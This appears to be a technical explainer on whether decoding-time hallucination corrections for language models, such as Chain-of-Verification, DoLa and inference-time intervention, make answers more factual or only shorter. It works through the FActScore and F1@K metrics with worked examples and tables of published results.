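# Whether decoding-time hallucination corrections make text more factual or only remove content

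## How factual precision is scored and why saying less can raise it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent statements that are false. Developers can try to reduce this by retraining the model or by checking and editing a finished draft. Decoding-time correction instead changes the output while the model generates it, without changing the model itself. Such a method might shift the probabilities of the next word, favour content that several sampled drafts share, or look up evidence for a doubtful passage and have the model rewrite it.

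Researchers often judge these methods by factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. A revision can raise this share by correcting a false claim, making it vaguer, or removing it. For example, if a draft biography says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, a revision could give the correct year, 1955, say "in the 1950s", or leave the date out. All three changes raise precision, but only the first tells the reader the year Ma was born.

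### From an answer to a score

Much of this work uses or adapts a metric called FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They considered a sentence too large to mark true or false, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For example, the phrase "born in 1951 in Paris" yields two atomic claims, one giving the wrong year mentioned above and one giving the correct place. The phrase comes from an illustrative biography in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023).

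Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators revised it. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, in which a search step retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and a language model uses them to label the claim true or false. For each system, the best variant's average score was within two percentage points of the human score. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, however, and the automatic version is less reliable on single claims, which matters when tracing what happened to a particular claim.

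Write T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number that the source supports. Then

factual precision = S / T

and FActScore is the mean of S / T over all the answers that the model did not decline to give. Because it is a mean of ratios, a one-claim answer weighs as much as a sixty-claim answer. If one answer has 1 supported claim out of 1 and another has 10 out of 20, the mean is 0.75, although only 11 of the 21 claims (0.52) have support. For the same reason, multiplying a published precision by a published average length gives an estimate of S and no more.

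Claims can also be unsupported without being false. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were presumably true, and a method that removes every unsupported claim would remove those too.

The counts also depend on how claims are extracted. Song and colleagues found that an earlier tool split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute, and skips advice and opinion. So S and T from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same pipeline to count them.

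### Refusals and very short answers

The published definition leaves refusals out of the average, so they don't lower a model's score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. Counting every refusal as a zero changes the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, which halves the gap. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure, so declining the obscure ones would raise its average without any new knowledge.

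FActScore's definition has no length penalty, but the code released by Min (2023) applies one by default. When an answer has ten claims or fewer, the code multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/T), where T is the number of claims. This factor is 1 at ten claims, 0.89 at nine, 0.37 at five, and about 0.0001 at one. According to the package's PyPI page, *FActScore*, ten claims correspond to roughly two sentences, and users can switch the penalty off. The package returns the score both with and without the penalty, so a reported "FActScore" may be either one.

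The scoring code skips any answer from which it extracts no claims, so an empty answer is not penalized, while an answer with a single true claim scores close to zero. Automatic refusal detection is off by default, so the code runs claim extraction on an apology as it would on any other text. None of this affects a correction that cuts a biography from 40 claims to 20.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model that often abstains or writes fewer facts may score higher. They left recall (the coverage of what an answer should contain) to future work and advised reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

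Counting supported claims can reverse a ranking based on precision. In the figures on the package page, Alpaca 65B has higher precision than Vicuna 13B, 55.6 to 46.6 (both are open models from 2023). But Alpaca averaged 17.1 claims per answer and Vicuna 50.9, so Alpaca made roughly 10 supported claims per answer and Vicuna roughly 24, or 18 if Vicuna's refusals count as empty answers.

### Recall at K and F1@K

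Measuring recall properly would take a list of everything that belongs in the answer. The common shortcut, which Song and colleagues took over from SAFE, a 2024 metric by Wei and colleagues, is to fix a number K of supported claims and treat an answer that reaches it as complete. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, set out the formulas:

recall at K = S / K, capped at 1

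F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

F1@K is 0 when S is 0. It is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which sits closer to the lower one. (The formula for S printed in the VeriScore paper has a stray division by the number of claims; the text makes clear that S is a count.)

The choice of K can change results. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced in a given domain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) calls K semi-arbitrary and reports S directly. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead matches answers against a list of reference facts.

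As long as S does not exceed K, the formula shrinks to something easier to reason with:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Each supported claim adds to the top, and each claim of any kind adds to the bottom.

### One answer, four edits

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 12 true and 8 false, and the source is perfect, so a claim is supported exactly when it is true. The answer's precision is 0.60. Each of the four edits below raises it to 0.80, with K set at 20.

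| Version | True (S) | False | Total (T) | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct 4 false claims | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delete 5 false claims | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Cut to 8 true and 2 false | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Replace 4 false claims with vaguer true ones | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

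All four edits score 0.80 on FActScore, even with the length penalty on, because the penalty applies only below ten claims and the shortest version has exactly ten. F1@20 distinguishes them better, ranking the corrections highest and the heavy cut below the original. But the vaguer rewrite scores the same as the real corrections in every column, because "born in the 1950s" counts as much as "born in 1955".

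In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of this weakness and found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy discards claims that other claims already imply and weights the rest by how surprising they are, given trivial background such as "this person exists", so a vague claim would get less credit than a specific one. Plain S, precision and F1@K do not weight claims this way.

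Tian and colleagues use a stricter test, called strict improvement, which requires more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. On biographies and medical questions, only fine-tuning on answers ranked by FActScore passed the test on both tasks. The other approaches, including decoding-time methods, improved one count but worsened the other. In the table above, correcting four claims is a strict improvement, but unfortunately so is making them vaguer. Deleting five false claims fails because the number of true claims stays at 12, which seems a little too strict, since the edit removed nothing true.

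### When deletion raises precision

How good does a method have to be at spotting falsehoods before deletion raises its score? Suppose it deletes d claims, of which s are supported, and leaves at least one claim standing. The new precision is (S − s) / (T − d). Cross-multiplying shows that this exceeds S / T exactly when

s / d < S / T

Deleting claims raises precision when the deleted claims are, as a group, less accurate than the whole answer. If d of the answer's T claims are deleted, precision rises by d / (T − d) times the difference between the two accuracies. In the heavy cut above, 40% of the ten deleted claims were true, compared with 60% of all twenty claims, so precision rises by 10/10 × 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

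Removing claims raises precision whenever those claims are less accurate, on average, than the whole answer. If 60% of an answer's claims are true, a filter could remove a group of claims that is 55% true and precision would still rise, even though most of the removed claims were correct. Stopping early, without any filter, should also raise the score on average, because Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies were markedly less precise than the earlier parts in all three systems they tested.

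F1@K is harder to raise by deletion than precision is, but it can still rise when true claims are lost. By the short formula, when S is at most K, deletion raises F1@K if the accuracy of the deleted claims is below half the current F1@K. For the 20-claim answer, that threshold is 0.30. Deleting eight claims, two of them true, leaves 10 true claims out of 12, which raises precision to 0.83 and F1@20 from 0.60 to 0.63. When S is well above K, deleting true claims does not lower recall until S falls to K. Any reported gain in F1@K should therefore be accompanied by S.

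Scores that count only errors raise a similar doubt. *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoding-time correction for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. OSCAR runs several such processes in parallel, finds the positions where they disagree, masks those again and has the model refill them using retrieved evidence. One of its reported measures is the reduction in hallucinated spans on RAGTruth, a dataset that marks such spans word by word. Deleting a span would lower that count just as correcting it would. The mechanism is better evidence of correction than the count, because a refilled span has as many positions as the old one. This leaves less room for plain deletion, but plenty of room for vaguer wording.

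Retraining a model for precision, which is different from correcting it during decoding, can raise precision while reducing the number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own most precise answers. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model a factual reward only for the truthfulness of its claims. Its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. On LongWiki, a separate test of long answers, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall at 32 fell from 0.661 to 0.369 and F1@32 from 0.511 to 0.422.

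This loss does not always occur. On another benchmark, LongFact, recall at 64 for the same model rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0. But an automatic judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the added facts were irrelevant. In an early run, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Because such claims are supported, they raise precision, S and F1@K even though they don't answer the prompt.

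### Net totals and matched claims

Comparing S and T before and after a correction shows only the net change. If an answer goes from 12 true claims to 16, with the total fixed at 20, the correction may have repaired four errors and changed nothing else, or it may have repaired seven errors and made three true claims false.

To tell whether a revision corrected claims or only removed them, an auditor has to match the claims in the two versions one by one. For each claim in the original answer, the auditor records whether the revision kept it, corrected it, made it vaguer, removed it or made it false. Claims that appear only in the revision are additions. This matching is slow, and few papers do it.

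This would help with FactCorrector, the method of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, which edits a finished draft. Its feedback marks false claims for correction and unverified claims for removal. The method accepts a revision if precision has gone up, and by the rule above, a deletion can easily raise precision. In the paper's worked example, precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93, but this increase combines the effects of corrections and removals.

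*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) traces 160 flagged claims through a system that checks its own answers against the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology and rewrites what fails. Of 59 real hallucinations, the system corrected 38 and narrowed 8. Another 6 stayed unresolved, correction introduced new harm in 4, and 3 persisted through correction or had mixed outcomes. The audit also found 15 correct claims that the checker wrongly rejected and the system rewrote into errors.

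Another 11 claims were medically defensible but had no support in this collection of guidelines, and the system weakened them until they passed. Each of these can look like a success in a before-and-after count, because an unsupported claim became a supported one, even though a defensible statement lost content.

### Why a reader may still want the deletion

Deletion can still be a good edit. Someone checking a drug dose may well prefer five true sentences to ten of which four are wrong, because with the longer answer they would have to find out which four. Chen and colleagues say the choice between two versions of their own model depends on whether one prefers accuracy and relevance or more detail.

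Deletion can also be the more reliable repair. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)

 compares repairs of answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents, and all three of its automatic judges found more remaining hallucination after rewriting than after removal alone. The price shows in one of its examples, a claim that joined an unsupported date to a supported prison term: deletion took out both.

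As a rough measure, suppose each true claim adds 1 to an answer's value to the reader and each false claim subtracts c. The original answer, with 12 true and 8 false claims, is then worth 12 − 8c, and the version cut to 8 true and 2 false claims is worth 8 − 2c. The cut version is worth more when c exceeds two thirds, even though its F1@20 is lower. At c = 1, where a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the cut version is worth 6 and the original 4. If c exceeds 4, deleting five false claims from the original is better than correcting four, because deletion leaves three false claims and correction leaves four.

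## Chain-of-Verification: a higher score with fewer facts

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta AI and ETH Zürich tested whether a language model could find and fix its own errors by questioning its own draft, without a search engine or retraining. The method revises a finished draft, so it is not strictly a decoding-time correction, but researchers working on decoding-time methods often use it as a baseline. The paper reports the number of facts per answer alongside the FActScore, so readers can estimate how much of the gain came from saying less.

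### Draft, question, answer, revise

The same model carries out all four steps, with a different prompt for each. It writes a draft, writes questions to test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and rewrites the draft using the answers. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

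This can work because a model often answers a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. On list questions of this kind, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Knowing that Clinton was born in Chicago justifies taking her off the list, but it doesn't supply another politician from New York.

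The variants differ mainly in what the model's context contains when it answers the questions. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in context, and it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The factored variant puts each question in a separate prompt without the draft. Factor+revise adds another prompt, in which the model compares each original fact with the new answer and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

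The examples in the cross-check prompt lead the model to remove wrong facts. After "consistent" the model copies the fact, after "partially consistent" it copies only the part that is consistent, and after "inconsistent" it writes nothing. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the aim as disregarding the inconsistent facts and regenerating the answer from the consistent ones. The highest-scoring variant therefore seems to remove errors more than it corrects them, although the model could still replace a wrong birth year with the right one, because the final prompt also contains the verification answers.

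### What happened to the biographies

The team tested the method on Llama 65B, an open Meta model from early 2023, using the biography prompts from the FActScore paper. The baseline was the same model with three example biographies in its prompt. The first two columns of figures below are published. The others are estimates, with supported facts calculated as the score times the number of facts, and F1@K calculated from those averages.

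| Version | FActScore | Facts | Supported (est.) | Unsupported (est.) | F1@16 (est.) | F1@10 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

All three variants raise the FActScore, but only factor+revise also raises F1@K. Its precision rises by 15.5 points, while its F1 rises by about 9 points at K = 10 and 5 points at K = 16. The joint and factored variants fall slightly below the baseline at both values. Factor+revise stays ahead of the baseline until K reaches about 64, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice between K = 10 and K = 16.

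If the revisions only deleted facts, the joint variant would have removed 3.8 facts per biography, about 39% of them supported, and the factored variant 4.9, about 37% of them supported. Removing either group would raise precision, because both are less accurate than the draft as a whole. It would not raise F1@16, which requires that less than about 28% of the removed facts be supported. Factor+revise would have removed 4.3 facts, only about 12% of them supported, so it was far better at picking out the false ones.

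The cross-check therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. Going from joint to factored adds 2.9 points of FActScore but lowers the estimated number of supported facts. Going from factored to factor+revise adds 1.3 supported facts and removes 0.7 unsupported ones. Perhaps the explicit "consistent" label helps keep true facts that a free rewrite would lose, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

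None of the variants strictly improves on the baseline on these estimates, but factor+revise falls short by only half a fact, which is too small a difference to rely on. If more accurate biographies also tend to be longer, the multiplication underestimates the number of supported facts, and a modest difference in that tendency between baseline and revision could eliminate the shortfall. The length penalty in the released FActScore code, if the team left it on, would also make the estimates for the shorter versions too low. The safest reading is that factor+revise roughly halved the unsupported facts and left the number of supported ones about the same. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model replaced errors with correct information.

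### Lists and short answers

No estimate is needed for the list questions, because the team reported correct and incorrect names separately. One set had 56 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. The baseline gave an average of 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones per question. The best variant on this set, called two-step, answers all the verification questions in one prompt that leaves out the draft. It gave an average of 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones, and precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

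The revision removed more than a third of the correct names, a loss Dhuliawala and colleagues call "relatively small". It is small compared with the 2.27 wrong names removed, but the lists had few correct names to begin with. Each question had around 600 correct answers in the database, and the revised lists averaged about one name, so someone who wanted a few reliable names would often get none.

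Fewer correct answers are lost on a harder set built from Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films. The factored variant reduced correct answers only from 0.55 to 0.52, and wrong ones from 4.05 to 1.52. However, some figures in this part of the table are inconsistent. The two-step variant's 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong answers would give a precision of 0.49, but the table gives 0.21, so the count of wrong answers is probably a misprint. The factored variant's counts imply a precision of 0.25, but the table gives 0.22.

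The wording of the questions also affected precision on the same set. With factored answering, precision was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes/no questions. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests. ChatGPT gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birth date as 29 July 1957, but answered yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July.

The best evidence that the method can correct answers, rather than only remove them, comes from MultiSpanQA, a set of questions with several short answers each. One of them asks who invented the first printing press and in what year. Recall is measured against a list of known answers, so deleting text can't raise it. On 418 questions, the factored variant raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so its final answers contained correct items that the baseline lacked.

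These questions suit the method unusually well. A verification question about when the printing press was invented produces an item that the final answer needs, whereas one about where Clinton was born doesn't. The team also chose factual questions with short answers because the model was more likely to answer them correctly.

### The clipping check

Dhuliawala and colleagues addressed the objection about length by arguing that FActScore is normalized, so scores remain comparable even though some models produce fewer facts than others. To check this, they clipped the answers of the most verbose model in their table, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences. The model had averaged 64.9 facts per biography, and clipping raised its score only from 41.3 to 42.7.

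Stopping earlier is not enough on its own to produce large gains. Clipping the answers removed later sentences, which are less accurate, but raised the score by only 1.4 points, compared with 15.5 points for factor+revise.

But clipping removes whatever comes last, true or false, while Chain-of-Verification removes claims that fail the model's own checks. A test of clipping therefore can't measure how much of the gain came from selective deletion. The clipped answers were also still long. At 4.4 claims per sentence, the rate Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT, ten sentences would contain about 44 claims, several times as many as the revised Llama 65B biographies.

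Normalization also doesn't make the answers equally informative. On the same rough assumption, clipping cut the supported facts per biography from about 27 to 19 while raising the score. The paper's comparison with other systems has the same problem. Llama 65B with factor+revise scored 71.4, ahead of PerplexityAI, which uses web search, at 61.6 and ChatGPT at 58.7. But PerplexityAI averaged 40.8 facts per biography and ChatGPT 34.7, or about 25 and 20 supported facts, compared with fewer than 9 for the revised Llama.

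### Later tests

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), a paper on a method that checks each sentence as the model writes it, copied the scores of 55.9 and 71.4 into its results table but left out the fact counts of 16.6 and 12.3. Its own method scored 72.9 on the same model. Without the number of facts for each method, the 1.5-point lead is hard to interpret.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, did report the number of facts when they ran Chain-of-Verification on newer models. Their description best matches the factored variant, because the model answers the questions independently and they mention no separate cross-check. On Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.8% while the number of facts fell from 16.8 to 9.8. On the 70B model, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.0% while the number of facts fell from 20.0 to 16.5. Neither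 gain was statistically significant.

By the same multiplication as before, the number of supported facts fell from about 8.9 to 5.4 for the 7B model and from 12.6 to 10.6 for the 70B model. If deletion explains the whole change, about 51% of the facts the 7B model removed were supported, compared with 53% of the facts in its original answer, so deleting facts at random would have worked nearly as well. F1@16 fell from about 0.54 to 0.42 for the 7B model and from 0.70 to 0.65 for the 70B model.

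For comparison, Wang and colleagues' method samples ten answers, keeps the facts that the other samples support, and has the model write a new answer from them. On the 7B model this reached 67.7% with 14.9 facts, or about 10.1 supported facts, more than the original had. The final answer is still shorter than the original, but true facts from other samples can replace the ones it loses.

In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), another group at Meta, tested factor+revise itself with two Llama 3.1 models on four sets of prompts. They measured F1@K with VeriScore, setting K between 31 and 55 depending on the prompt set.

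| F1@K (%) | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| with factor+revise | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| with factor+revise | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |

F1 fell in seven of the eight comparisons, slightly on the 70B model and badly on the 8B model. The team explains that the method often produced shorter answers, with high precision but much lower recall. They did not publish the counts needed to tell how many true claims were lost. Their setup also put a method that shortens answers at a disadvantage, because the prompts asked for as many specific details as possible and the values of K were high. Part of the drop may also come from the third-party implementation they adapted.

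Giving the 70B model retrieved documents during verification raised it above its unmodified scores on all four sets, for example from 64.3 to 67.4 on LongFact. Simply putting retrieved documents in the original prompt scored even higher on all four sets, reaching 72.7 on LongFact.

Chain-of-Verification doesn't always shorten a text. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) ran a version without worked examples in the prompt, and it often returned much longer summaries. Dhuliawala and colleagues had noted that the examples largely determined the length of their model's answers. So the prompt, as well as the checking, may have helped shorten the biographies.

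The longer summaries could still lose content. One summary reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured an image of Pandora's Cluster, a group of galaxies, but wrongly said that "biologists" had used the telescope. Verification with Google results removed the error and added a long explanation that the telescope is not for biology. The revised text said only that the telescope can capture images of the cluster, not that it had done so.

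Removing claims helps less when the answer is a single value. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a study of questions about molecules and crystals, used Chain-of-Verification without outside tools as a baseline. Among the questions the model committed to answering, its error rate went from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecules and 5.8% to 6.0% for crystals, which the study treats as essentially unchanged. On formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is, errors went from 31.3% to 29.5% once the scoring handled minus signs consistently. The study's explanation is that the model cannot supply a reference value it does not have.

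## DoLa and inference-time intervention: counting right and wrong facts separately

Unlike Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and inference-time intervention (ITI) act while the model generates text. Neither looks up evidence or deletes claims, but both can change how many facts an answer contains, because changing one early word can alter everything that follows. Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts separately for both methods, and the results depend heavily on the starting model and the kind of question.

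### How DoLa chooses the next token

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the last layer's output alone. *DoLa*, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), also uses predictions from earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, predictions of words like "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates kept changing until the last few. The team took these late changes as a sign of factual knowledge entering the prediction, so DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one.

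For each token, DoLa does the following:

1. It computes next-token probabilities from the last layer, N, and from a set of candidate earlier layers.
2. It picks the candidate layer, M, whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. It discards every token whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. It scores each remaining token x by

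score(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) )

where q_N and q_M are the probabilities from the two layers. A softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities.

The DoLa paper uses the capital of Washington State as an example; the probabilities here are made up. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 at both the earlier and final layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, ordinary decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa gives Seattle a score of log 1 = 0 and Olympia a score of log 6, or about 1.8, so it chooses Olympia.

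Step 3 keeps DoLa from choosing an implausible token just because its probability rose from almost nothing to slightly more. It also limits what DoLa can correct. If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the top token is the only one DoLa can choose.

The premise is also open to doubt, because a token's probability can grow across the layers as the model becomes more confident in a mistake (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*). Chuang and colleagues also penalize repeated tokens, since DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences. That penalty could itself affect the length and content of an answer.

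### How ITI shifts activations

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) change a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. They work on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. To prepare, they ran 5,918 question-answer pairs, with each answer labelled true or false, through LLaMA 7B and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using that output alone. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

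ITI keeps only the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these it computes a direction θ, pointing from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. While the model writes, ITI changes the head's output a to

a + α σ θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction and α sets the strength. The main experiments used 48 heads and a strength of 15. A given head gets the same shift at every token and for every question, so the shift contains no information about the particular fact the user wants.

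### Truthful and informative answers

Both teams tested their methods on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge marks each answer as truthful or not, and separately as informative or not. This paired measure predates FActScore and guards against a similar problem. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model that always refuses gets a perfect truthfulness score. Of four large models from that time, at least one was truthful on 74% of the questions, and at least one was both truthful and informative on only 45%.

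Chuang and colleagues published truthful and informative rates and a joint score, which Huang describes as the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Subtracting the joint score from each rate gives the other two columns below. Each cell shows the percentage of answers before and after DoLa.

| LLaMA model | True and informative | False but informative | True but uninformative |
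|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 69.4 → 57.5 | 3.5 → 1.3 |
| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.2 → 50.3 | 6.4 → 4.2 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 37.3 → 43.3 | 30.8 → 7.3 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 49.7 → 45.5 | 15.4 → 5.1 |

DoLa made these gains without refusing more often. On three of the four models, it gave more true, informative answers and fewer false ones. The main change in the 33B model was that it answered questions it had previously declined, and some of the new answers were false. Its truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, although the paper's text says that DoLa consistently raises truthfulness.

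Two of the paper's examples from the 33B model show both effects. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model originally answered July 4, 1776, and with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. Asked about the effects of red shoes, its original answer was no comment, and with DoLa it answered that they make hiding harder.

ITI tends to have the opposite effect. In one comparison on LLaMA 7B, it raised the truthful rate from 31.6% to 49.1% and the joint score from 30.5% to 43.5%. The gap between the two, which reflects truthful but uninformative answers, widened from 1.1 to 5.6 points. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained for conversation, it widened from 4.1 to 14.6 points.

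As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention, the joint score first rose and then fell. They also counted the questions the model answered with "I have no comment" and described a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They leave the choice of strength to users, who can raise it if they are especially worried about false answers. The intervention also raised LLaMA 7B's cross-entropy on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 2.16 to 2.48.

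ITI also raised accuracy on three other question sets, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. But these were multiple-choice tests, in which the model only ranks fixed answers, so they can't show whether ITI makes free text less informative.

ITI's results on more recent models are mixed. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ITI as a baseline for their method on six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Truthfulness rose on all six, but informativeness fell on three and the joint score fell on two. On Llama 3 8B, truthfulness rose from 89.1% to 94.9%, but informativeness fell from 79.2% to 72.4% and the joint score fell slightly. On Gemma 2 9B, informativeness rose from 73.2% to 90.9%.

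Refusals may not explain all of the losses. The paper's text says ITI increased refusals for Llama 2 7B, but its table shows refusals falling from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. If the table is right, the extra uninformative answers were vague, irrelevant or garbled, and a count of refusals would miss them.

The joint score can rise even when informativeness falls. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ActAdd, an activation-shifting baseline, raised the joint score of Llama 3 8B by 13%, but informativeness fell noticeably. The paper's own method raised the joint score by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%.

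### Counting facts in longer answers

TruthfulQA scores each short answer as a whole, so it can't measure whether a paragraph has lost two true facts out of twelve. Tian and colleagues looked for such losses in biographies and medical answers, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They held out 59 people and 50 medical conditions for testing, with one prompt per person and six questions per condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?"

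Most comparisons started with Llama-1 and Llama-2 models fine-tuned on sampled answers to the same kinds of prompt. The team then applied DoLa or ITI and used FActScore to count correct and incorrect facts. A medical fact also had to be relevant to count as correct. ITI had an advantage on this metric because its probes were trained on facts that FActScore had already labelled.

In the team's plot of correct against incorrect facts, neither DoLa nor ITI strictly improved on the fine-tuned model. The table below gives the average counts and the published precision. F1@20 is an estimate from those counts.

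| Model and task | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Precision | F1@20 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | Fine-tuned | 13.78 | 12.16 | 0.568 | 0.60 |
| | with DoLa | 11.75 | 3.84 | 0.754 | 0.66 |
| | with ITI | 11.67 | 6.69 | 0.669 | 0.61 |
| Llama-1, medical | Fine-tuned | 10.75 | 6.31 | 0.630 | 0.58 |
| | with DoLa | 8.03 | 5.91 | 0.576 | 0.47 |
| | with ITI | 8.91 | 5.16 | 0.633 | 0.52 |
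| Llama-2, biographies | Fine-tuned | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 0.65 |
| | with DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 0.696 | 0.68 |
| | with ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 | 0.760 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2, medical | Fine-tuned | 11.75 | 6.75 | 0.635 | 0.61 |
| | with DoLa | 9.72 | 4.38 | 0.690 | 0.57 |
| | with ITI | 10.97 | 4.06 | 0.730 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | Original | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 0.84 |
| | with DoLa | 21.00 | 5.19 | 0.802 | 0.89 |
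| Llama-2-Chat, medical | Original | 9.63 | 5.50 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
| | with DoLa | 11.50 | 8.25 | 0.582 | 0.58 |

(The published precision is not always the ratio of the average counts. For the fine-tuned Llama-1 biographies, the counts give 0.531.)

The table contains ten comparisons between a method and its starting model. In six of them, the method produces fewer correct and fewer incorrect facts, and in three it produces more of both. Only DoLa on the Llama-2-Chat biographies produces more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones.

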